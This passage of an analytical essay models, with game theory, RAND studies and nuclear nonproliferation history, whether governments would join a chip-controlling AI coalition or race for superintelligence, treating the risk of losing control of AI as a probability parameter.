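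at time t, where k sets the overall pace. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies start at 2 and 1. By the time the first has reached 10, the second has reached only 1.67, and a ratio of two to one has become six to one. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates it would have stayed at two to one.

Davidson then adds trade, which shifts the comparison from single countries to trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together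 already produce more than half.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Followers copy what leaders had to discover, and American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling to factories in Germany and other countries, since most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. A leader would have to make a large, coordinated effort to stop this spread, and would lose some income by doing so. Davidson thinks this effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a coalition would be uncomfortably similar to an AI club, which the Chinese government could see as a way for the club's founders to win the prize, whatever limits they promised to accept.

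*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models when an economic lead compounds and when it fades. It runs thousands of simulations, over wide ranges of assumptions, of how the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, deployment and hardware change over time. In some, diffusion and slow investment erode the lead, while in others a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. This can happen even if AI never improves itself, because wide use produces data for better models and income for more hardware. A follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later.

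The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, and it leaves out accidents and loss of control, so it describes what could happen if conditions were favourable. If wide use of AI drives growth, club members could cap training and still grow faster than an outsider by running existing models on far more chips. The ordinary loss from denial, D, would then increase every year, which would strengthen the case for joining.

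### Power through wide use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have favoured the countries that spread them most widely through their economies. Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power, largely because it trained many more ordinary engineers and spread machine-based production across many industries. Japan led in much of consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

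*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades because organisations must change how they work. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them.

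The diffusion argument is persuasive for hospitals and armies but weaker for AI research, where the people who build the tools are also their first users and can adopt them within weeks. A leader's models could therefore improve very quickly while its economy changed slowly. The argument is mainly an objection to the later steps, from better models to economic and military power.

A recent RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), starts from a similar view. It describes five related races, only one of which is to build the most advanced AI. Borrowing an image from Ding, Jackson compares the competition to a sprint followed by a marathon in which countries put AI to use. Throughout, they also suffer harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that loses the sprint can still come out ahead if it manages those harms better, because the outcome depends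 on net benefit over many years. On this view, a club's safety rules could recover part of their cost if they prevented expensive accidents.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think it is dangerous to believe that whoever comes first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could get through a period of rapid change no matter who was ahead. If this worked, the rival would also gain less from winning, which would reduce its V.

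### What governments declare and what they fund

American statements have moved between these views. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Rendall and colleagues record that President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

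The Action Plan is more modest than its title suggests. It associates victory with having the largest AI ecosystem, which would let the United States set standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Its measures include lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, adoption across government and exports of American AI to allies. Most of these measures fit Ding's view. The plan also supports tighter chip export controls, which fit either view.

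Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found relatively little government investment in frontier systems in 2025, and took this as a sign that no race to AGI was under way. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched that November, applies AI to scientific research using the Department of Energy's data and supercomputers, although his order compared it to the Manhattan Project. The large sums for frontier AI come from companies, such as the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 for their Stargate data centres. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government that expected the winner to rule the world would be unlikely to do.

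China's main AI policy openly focuses on putting AI to use. In August 2025 its State Council issued the "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI in science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China's armed forces also expect AI to change warfare, and a 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI.

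Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal in September 2025, and the company had already promised 380 billion yuan for AI and cloud computing over three years. But Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. Some of them stand to gain from that claim. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that certain rules on copyrighted training material would harm America's chances against China.

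None of this shows what leaders privately believe. A government may spend little on frontier AI because its companies spend a lot, and the spending is hard to sort by purpose because a data centre built to serve customers can also train a stronger model. China might have a secret project, although Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary scale would be very hard to hide. The public evidence suggests that both governments consider AI extremely important, but that neither has organised its budget around a decisive prize.

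That could change quickly. Aschenbrenner expected both governments to take AGI much more seriously as its capabilities and revenues grew, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one. A government that signed an agreement when it thought V was 1.5 might reconsider a year later if it then thought V was 5.

### Gains measured against a rival's

Governments may also care about how their gains compare with a rival's. Political scientists call these relative gains. In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that a state may refuse a deal that would benefit it if its partner would benefit more, because the partner could later become an enemy. In his formula, with the letters changed, a deal that brings a state a gain of a and its partner a gain of b is worth

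a − k(b − a)

to the first state, where k measures how much it minds the gap. Suppose an AI club would bring China a gain of 2 and the United States a gain of 5, because the limits would hold an American lead in place. China would be better off in absolute terms, but it would refuse if k were above two-thirds.

Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that this problem is worst between two states and shrinks as the number of states grows. If the same deal covered ten states of equal importance, and the other eight gained 2 each, the average gain among China's nine partners would be 2.33. China would be only 0.33 behind and would refuse only if k were above 6. If it stayed out while the rest joined, it would also fall behind all of them. Snidal's result is encouraging for most potential members of an AI club, but it helps much less with the two contenders, since each is watching mainly the other.

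Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, asked why a state should care if another gains more. The states in his model care only about their own gains, but a state that gains more now may be able to use the advantage to attack later. They can accept unequal deals when war would be very destructive, but not when an attacker could expect to gain more than it lost. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons therefore matters to the decision to join. If China's warheads prevent the United States from turning an AI lead into conquest or blackmail, China can tolerate a club that benefits the United States more, but if AI could disarm China, no supply of chips would make up for the risk of letting the United States pull ahead.

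### What each view implies for V

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts about a decisive advantage in a table of payoffs. At first, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 4, which makes V about 1.33 on the scale used here. After they allow for the ways a lead might fail to bring dominance, racing alone is also worth 3, so V is 1 and a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They intend the numbers only as a ranking. The values of V below are also illustrations, and each is listed with the D that the joining condition requires at two different odds outside the coalition.

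| What the government expects | V | D needed at q = 0.1 | D needed at q = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide use matters most and leads fade | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Strategic monopoly, but it wants only security | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Subnuclear dominance | 2 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Strategic monopoly, and it wants to dominate | 10 | 1.00 | 3.86 |

In the first row, even a modest chip embargo could be enough. An embargo would also hurt more on this view, because the government wants chips mainly to spread AI through its economy.

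The two rows for a strategic monopoly differ because two governments could expect the same power from a lead and value it differently. Katzke and Futerman note that advocates of an American race usually justify it as defence, to stop an adversary from getting there first. If every member of a club kept to strict limits, no member would be such an adversary, and a government that wanted only security would gain little from winning. Its V could be low even if it fully accepted Aschenbrenner's account of the technology. It would worry instead that another member might cheat, and more chips would not ease that worry.

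A state that believes small leads compound will set V high, but if it is short of chips, it should also expect to fall further behind a rival that keeps racing, which makes q small. Aschenbrenner thought China could avoid this by making enough chips with an older process, building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. Strict limits would give an outsider another way to catch up, because if the members stopped at an agreed ceiling, even a state with poor chips could slowly pass them unless they noticed and responded in time.

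## Shared danger and the rival's choice

The condition for joining has so far assumed that a state that builds the most advanced AI stays in control of it. Many AI researchers doubt this. If the system escaped control, every state could lose everything, including the one that won the race. This danger makes winning less attractive, so it might persuade a state to join even if no chip embargo would. But its effect depends on what the state expects its rival to do, because holding back gives little protection if the rival races ahead and loses control of its own system.

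### How much danger it takes

Let r be the probability that winning turns out to be worth nothing because the AI escapes control. On average, winning is then worth (1 − r)V, and joining pays when

D > q[(1 − r)V − 1] / (1 − q).

With V = 5, q = 0.3 and no such risk, the required D was 1.71, which is impossible because a state cannot lose more than everything it has. If r is 0.5, winning is worth 2.5 on average, and the required D falls to 0.3 × 1.5 / 0.7, or about 0.64. The state would still have to lose almost two-thirds of everything it has. If r is above 1 − 1/V, winning is worth less than membership, and the state joins even without a penalty. That threshold is 80 per cent when V is 5 and 33 per cent when V is 1.5.

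A D of 0.1 is closer to what an embargo might achieve. With that penalty, the risk of losing control has to be at least this high before joining pays:

| Value of the prize (V) | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 18% | 27% |
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 62% | 72% | 75% | 78% |
| 10 | 71% | 81% | 86% | 88% | 89% |

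Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They think the risk in an unrestrained race would be higher, and use 10 per cent. Roussel and colleagues use 15 per cent for a wider class of catastrophes that includes permanent loss of control. Risks of this size can be enough to change the decision of a state that sees the prize as modest, but they are far too small to do so for a state with V = 5.

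The table treats human extinction as no worse for a government than the ruin of its own state, which not everyone would accept. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If a government ranks extinction below national ruin by 20 times the distance between ruin and membership, a risk of about 15 per cent is enough even at V = 5 and q = 0.3. The result therefore depends heavily on whether leaders see extinction as much worse than national ruin or as equally bad.

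### Danger that depends on the race

The risk also depends on how the states compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

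With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the model's formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent when every team knows them all. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to 0 and 42 per cent. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance is 80 per cent.

Information is harmful here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. By this logic, denying chips to the runner-up could make the world safer even if the runner-up never joined, as long as the leader used its longer lead to be careful. Aarne and Petrie make a related point about their own model, which treats the danger as fixed. A state almost sure to win could give up some of its advantage to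 reduce the risk, which would make racing attractive again. So r is probably lowest for the state with the best odds, which is also the hardest to bring into the coalition.

An outsider short of chips, by contrast, has no lead that would give it time for safety work, and cutting corners may be its only way to catch up. If it loses control of its system, the club's members suffer too.

### If the rival races anyway

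The condition above assumes that members obey the limits, so nobody else can win or cause a catastrophe. Suppose the rival will race whatever this state does, and the danger is the same whoever wins. Let L be the value of living under a victorious rival. If the state holds back, the rival wins and the state gets (1 − r)L on average. If it races, it gets (1 − r)[qV + (1 − q)L]. The factor (1 − r) cancels, so racing is better whenever V is greater than L, even if the risk of catastrophe is 90 per cent.

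Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would mean either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that cares only about survival, and considers those two outcomes equally bad, would go ahead because 10 per cent is the lower risk. It would stop only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

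The danger also cancels out in the RAND model presented in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two identical countries each choose a steady or an accelerated path to AGI, and exactly one of them gets there first. The winner receives A and the other country receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

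Against a steady rival, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its expected gain is

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

and it brings on the cost c. Against an accelerating rival it gains the same g, because it avoids a fall from 0.5 to x, but it pays nothing extra, since the rival has already brought on the cost for both. If g is larger than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than g, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both stay steady and one in which both accelerate. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

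Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so that g is 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss c is 2, and in a coordination game if it is 3. Even in the coordination game, each country has to believe that the other is likely enough to hold back. If it puts that probability at p, holding back is better when pc > g, or p > g/c. The country therefore has to be more than 80 per cent sure of its rival when c is 3, but only more than 20 per cent sure when c is 12. The required probability falls as the danger grows, but it never reaches zero.

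Katzke and Futerman think the trust needed would be low. They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for this kind of coordination game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps the last two payoffs, which would contradict their argument.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that inspection could be far from perfect and still be adequate. This follows from their payoffs, but the 10 is their assumption, and a state that valued mutual restraint at 3 would need to be more than 50 per cent sure.

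### Repeated choices

Governments can revise their choices as they go. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each country might stay steady until the other accelerates, and then accelerate for good. Assume for simplicity that both paths earn the same profits along the way, and let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. A country that breaks the pattern gains g only if AGI arrives in the same round, before its rival responds. But it also sets off a race that will end in the cost c. Their condition then reduces to

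c > hg.

With g at 2.4 and c at 2, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint can hold in the repeated game if h is below 83 per cent. If c is only 0.5, h must be below 21 per cent. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice a rival's acceleration and respond, so slow detection raises h, as does a belief that AGI is near. A club would therefore be easier to hold together while AGI seemed far away, but governments would then feel less need for one.

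Restraint is also easier if the steady path earns more in each round than acceleration does. Abraham and colleagues do not include export controls, but these would affect the same comparison, because a state that left the club and lost its supply of chips would earn less in every round until AGI arrived.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, is less optimistic about repetition. Root starts with a single round in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding repeated rounds makes the competition worse, as do decisive new weapons and the option of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time. Both papers therefore find that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

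In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the steady path is still a race that somebody wins, so it resembles a club with licences and safety tests more than one that stops frontier development. The model's countries are also identical, whereas denying chips to one of them would make them unequal. A country's choice in the model depends on how much accelerating would improve its odds of winning. If a shortage of chips meant that accelerating added only 0.1 to a country's chance of winning, instead of 0.3, g would fall from 2.4 to 0.8. With a shared cost of 3, that country would need to be only 27 per cent sure that its rival would stay on the steady path, instead of 80 per cent.

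### What an agreement leaves each side with

Aarne and Petrie expect trouble mainly from the state that is ahead. Under their inequality, a state gains by cheating only if the value of winning, times the chance of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, exceeds 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the state's chance of winning must be above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. They think inspectors could detect violations fast enough to keep a cheater's chance well below that. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, and the risk of catastrophe would have to rise to about one-third to return it to 0.74.

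They also write that the agreement is stable at any odds if the risk exceeds 1/V. This appears to be a slip, because their own inequality gives 1 − 1/V, which equals 1/V only when V is 2. When V is 10, the risk has to be above 90 per cent, not 10 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie think that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join. On the values in their example it would narrowly refuse, since racing is worth 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) and joining is worth 1, but it would join if the risk were 17 per cent instead of 10. They add that the other side could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. A state with a 20 per cent chance of winning gets only 0.27 from racing, so it has a strong reason to sign.

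Roussel and colleagues find that the state that is behind is more likely to refuse. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and concentrate on safety. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −C. If the winner takes all (W = 1), a safe loss is worth 0. A state that wins after pausing is always safe, while one that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (a safety level s of 0.85). The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

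With σ = 0.2 and two equal rivals, each has a 50 per cent chance of eventually winning safely if both pause. If one races, its chance of winning rises to 68 per cent, which includes a 58 per cent chance of a safe win and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The extra chance of a safe win makes racing worthwhile if C is below 0.76.

If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses reduces its chance of winning from 50 to 32 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 10 per cent. It therefore pauses alone only if C is at least 2.16. The danger doesn't cancel completely here because a state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely.

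Their formulas give the following values of C at which each state prefers to pause.

| Capability gap | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Leader, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the leader pauses | Laggard, if the leader races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.39 | 1.19 | 2.94 |
| 0.3 | Always pauses | 0.15 | 1.88 | 4.17 |
| 0.6 | Always pauses | Always pauses | 2.35 | 5.03 |

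Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". When the rivals are equal, both race if C is below 0.76 (Preemption). If C is between 0.76 and 2.16, each pauses if it expects the other to (Trust). If C is above 2.16, both pause whatever each expects the other to do (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Subversion, appears when the states are unequal. At a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it if C is between 0.15 and 1.88.

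The laggard is harder to deter because racing raises its chance of winning from 18 to 32 per cent and adds only a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, since the careful leader will probably win anyway. But however far behind the laggard is, it will join a pause if C is above about 2.5.

These thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. If W falls to 0.7, so that the loser keeps something, equal rivals accept a joint pause once C reaches 0.23. If σ falls to 0.1, which makes a small advantage more decisive, C has to reach 1.59.

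### What denial does to the state that is behind

None of these three models includes a chip embargo. But if an embargo widens the gap between the leader and the laggard, the last two models lead to opposite predictions about who will refuse an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the laggard is more likely to join because its odds of winning fall, while the leader becomes harder to satisfy. In Roussel's model, the leader becomes willing to pause and the laggard becomes more willing to race.

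At a gap of 0.3, a laggard that races against a paused leader has a 32 per cent chance of winning, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. On Aarne and Petrie's scale, with a prize of 1.5, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.85 × 0.32, or about 0.41. The agreement is worth 1, more than twice as much, so the laggard joins. In Roussel's model, the same laggard has a 27 per cent chance of a safe win if it races, compared with only 18 per cent if it pauses. It races unless it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh the difference.

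The models differ because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to the contest after an agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume that cooperation preserves the existing balance of power, so the laggard keeps its security and most of what it cares about. In Roussel's model, a pause makes the eventual winner safe but leaves the contest open, so the laggard gets only its small chance of winning. If V is the value of a safe win divided by the value of a joint pause, V is 2 for equal rivals. At a gap of 0.3, it is 1.2 for the leader and 5.5 for the laggard. In this model, an embargo that widened the gap would reduce the laggard's odds of winning, but it would also make membership less valuable to the laggard.

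Aarne and Petrie's assumption fits a lasting settlement that protects the weaker side, and Roussel's fits a temporary pause after which everyone starts again from where they stopped. A contender that has already lost access to chips would have good reason to see most offers as temporary pauses, after which it would resume the race from further back than if it had never faced an embargo.

Gan comes closest to modelling both effects. In the model, the two powers divide strategic control in the same proportions under an agreement as they would in an open race, so a stronger leader leaves the follower less to gain by signing. The agreement also weakens with time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, which lets a secret programme catch up faster and makes adequate monitoring more expensive. With equal shares, the agreement can last about 19 months, but it can last only about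 three if the leader would win 60 per cent of control in an open race.

Gan models hardware limits by slowing the follower down. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the time it would need to catch up with a paused leader from 12 months to 13.5, which gives the leader longer to detect cheating. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread adds more, bringing the time to 14.9 months, because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from those ideas. The values are illustrative, but they suggest that an embargo could make an agreement easier to police while making the follower less willing to sign it. Gan doesn't combine the slower follower with the less equal shares, so the model doesn't show which effect is larger.

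### Does a decisive prize bring its own danger?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a government should consider the potential gain from superintelligence and its danger together. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care most about survival. But a system able to overwhelm the world's strongest armed forces could also overwhelm its owner if it escaped. Its capabilities would also have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Racing would make this worse by drawing people and computing power away from safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a system outside anyone's control would not give anyone a decisive advantage.

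If they are right, the risk of losing control (r) rises with the value of the prize (V). A prize worth 10 with an 80 per cent risk of losing control is worth the same on average as a safe prize worth 2. At q = 0.1, the D needed for joining falls from 1.00 to 0.11. This would help an AI club recruit the governments it has most trouble attracting, those that expect the winner to dominate everyone else.

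Katzke and Futerman describe two other dangers. The first is that rivals might go to war to stop a project before it succeeds. The second is that the few people who control a superintelligence could dominate their own country as well as others, which in the United States could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect. This should worry citizens, but a leader who expected to be one of those few people might see that power as a benefit of winning.

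Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on a fast jump in capability. A state that expected to pull ahead through years of steady growth could believe in a large prize without believing in a large risk. They reply that rivals would then have time to interfere or catch up. That is a reason to doubt the prize, but a government that still believed in it would have no reason to raise its estimate of r.

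More danger can also weaken an agreement. Gan's agreement depends on each country's threat to resume racing if it catches its rival cheating. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, a mutual race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start such a race, so its threat is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made the race survivable enough, and the agreement can then last until about month 10. If the risk is 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation gains so little that the agreement lasts only a few days at the same monitoring cost. Katzke and Futerman expect shared awareness of the danger to make strong enforcement unnecessary. That is plausible if both governments are equally afraid,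 but a less frightened one could exploit the other's caution.

Governments may also judge the two kinds of risk differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a prospective one, and predicts that competing states will put relative capability ahead of safety. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. This worry seems realistic, because governments have long dealt with hostile rivals but have never faced a superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman themselves note that experts disagree about how hard it would be to control one.

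Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more concerned about AI. They point to the 2023 declaration in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the government AI safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity. But most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". A government can also set up a safety institute with little sacrifice, even if it thinks the danger is far too small to justify giving up the lead.

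Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, which they list as a limitation of their model. Differing perceptions could matter a great deal. Suppose two governments both have V = 2, q = 0.2 and D = 0.1, so that each should join if it puts the risk of losing control at 30 per cent or more. If one puts it at 35 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, the first is ready to join but the second stays out. The first then faces a rival that will race anyway, and if it thinks the danger is the same whoever wins, its greater fear no longer gives it a reason to hold back.

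## What nuclear history shows about bearing a penalty for a decisive weapon

No government has yet had to choose between joining an AI coalition and racing for superintelligence, so the numbers in these models are guesses. Nuclear weapons are the closest real test. Since the 1960s, several governments have badly wanted a bomb while knowing they could lose aid, trade or nuclear supplies over it. Some gave up the bomb, while others accepted the penalties. Belfield and O'Keefe both based their proposals on nuclear bargains, so the proposals depend partly on why these governments made different choices.

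### Why the visible cases are mostly failures

Sanctions rarely stop a weapons programme already under way. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found three successes in 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of his work with his reply, lists South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002 among the failures.

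But Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this rate is a poor measure of what the threat of sanctions achieves. A government considers the likely penalty before it starts a programme. If it depends heavily on the United States and believes the threat, it never starts, so the rate doesn't count its restraint. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose. Because of this selection effect, sanctions fall on the states least likely to give in.

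The visible success rate of sanctions can be misleading. Suppose 20 states would build a bomb if nobody objected, and 15 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions persuades 14 of the 15 never to start. The last one misjudges the threat, starts, is sanctioned and stops. The five independent states are also sanctioned but carry on. Counting only imposed sanctions would give one success in six, although the policy stopped 15 of the 20 states.

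Miller studies countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using a new dataset of American sanctions episodes and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the mid-1970s, Congress passed laws that committed the government to sanctioning states that took certain steps towards a bomb. Miller finds that countries that depended on the United States for trade, aid or troops became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after that, as we would expect if the threat of sanctions works. In his later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, he reports that the result holds after he accounts for the military threats that each country faced.

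The raw numbers also support this. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile published when Miller had just finished his doctorate. His thesis (Miller, 2014) adds that the recent aspirants were all outside the American sphere of influence.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also took effect in this period, in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls a few years later. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the sanctions laws did not. He also asks why export controls would have restrained only countries aligned with the United States, when the Soviet Union and the main European suppliers also took part in them.

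Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers, objects that Miller mostly infers what governments feared from what they did, when a government might hold back for domestic reasons unrelated to sanctions. Miller accepts this and says few of the relevant documents are open. The deterrent effect is probably real, but nobody knows how many of the countries that never started a nuclear weapons program were seriously tempted to.

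Timing therefore matters a great deal for an AI club. A threat to withhold chips could discourage a country that has not yet begun a frontier programme, and that success would be very hard to observe. The United States and China began theirs long ago, so they are much more like the 22 cases than like the countries that never started.

Imposed sanctions can still work when they surprise a government. Matthew Fuhrmann, another of the reviewers, describes two ways this has happened. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before the laws of the 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible. Iraq and Iran faced much broader international sanctions than they had expected. (Iran backed down only for a time, which may be why the total is three and not four.) China has lived with American chip controls since 2022, so it can no longer be surprised in the first way. A coalition much wider than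 it expects might surprise it in the second.

### Five states that wanted the bomb

Five cases show how much the circumstances varied. The first three states accepted the penalty, and the last two gave way.

| State | Main threat it saw | Dependence on the United States | What it lost or stood to lose | What others offered | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | India, which defeated it in 1971 | Considerable, but China was a second patron | American aid; a French plant for extracting plutonium | Combat aircraft in 1976; $3.2 billion in aid from 1981 | Tested weapons in 1998 |
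| India after 1974 | China, which defeated it in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964 | Low | Canadian nuclear cooperation; later, American reactor fuel | Little until suppliers reopened civilian nuclear trade in 2008 | Tested weapons in 1998 |
| North Korea | The United States and South Korea | Almost none | Trade and finance, with UN sanctions from 2006 | Fuel oil and two power reactors, under a 1994 agreement | Froze plutonium production for eight years, then tested a bomb in 2006 |
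| South Korea | North Korea, while American troops were leaving | Very high | The American alliance; finance for reactors; a French plutonium plant | Continued protection and help with nuclear power | Cancelled the plant in 1976 |
| Taiwan | China | Very high | Reactor fuel and military support | Continued supply and support | Agreed to stop in 1977; a second attempt ended in 1988 |

Dependence explains the difference between the two groups much better than the size of the threat does. Taiwan faced a threat at least as frightening as Pakistan's, from a nuclear-armed neighbour that claimed its whole territory. South Korea relied on American soldiers to survive an invasion, so losing the alliance could have brought about the disaster that the bomb was supposed to prevent. In the terms used earlier, its D was very large. North Korea, by contrast, had almost no trade or aid for the United States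 to cut off.

Even the successes needed constant attention. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the American threats and carried on anyway, either because it expected the United States to abandon it whatever it did or because it hoped to hide its progress. Taiwan's second attempt makes the hope of hiding quite plausible, since it ended only after a senior scientist defected and told the Americans. A guarantee, meanwhile, reduces the appeal of a bomb only as far as the protected state believes it. South Korea had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Yet in mid-1977, with President Carter planning to withdraw American ground troops, a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for a nuclear guarantee like Japan's. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had one.

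Pakistan depended on American aid too, but the penalty did not last. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and sent it military aid while largely ignoring its nuclear work. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, argues that inducements failed because Pakistan expected to get them whether or not it stopped that work. Miller thinks a larger offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have succeeded.

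The attempt to deny Pakistan the technology also went badly. France cancelled the plutonium plant in 1978 under American pressure, but Pakistan was already building centrifuges to enrich uranium, using designs taken from a plant in the Netherlands. The cancellation led it to rely on enriched uranium for a bomb instead.

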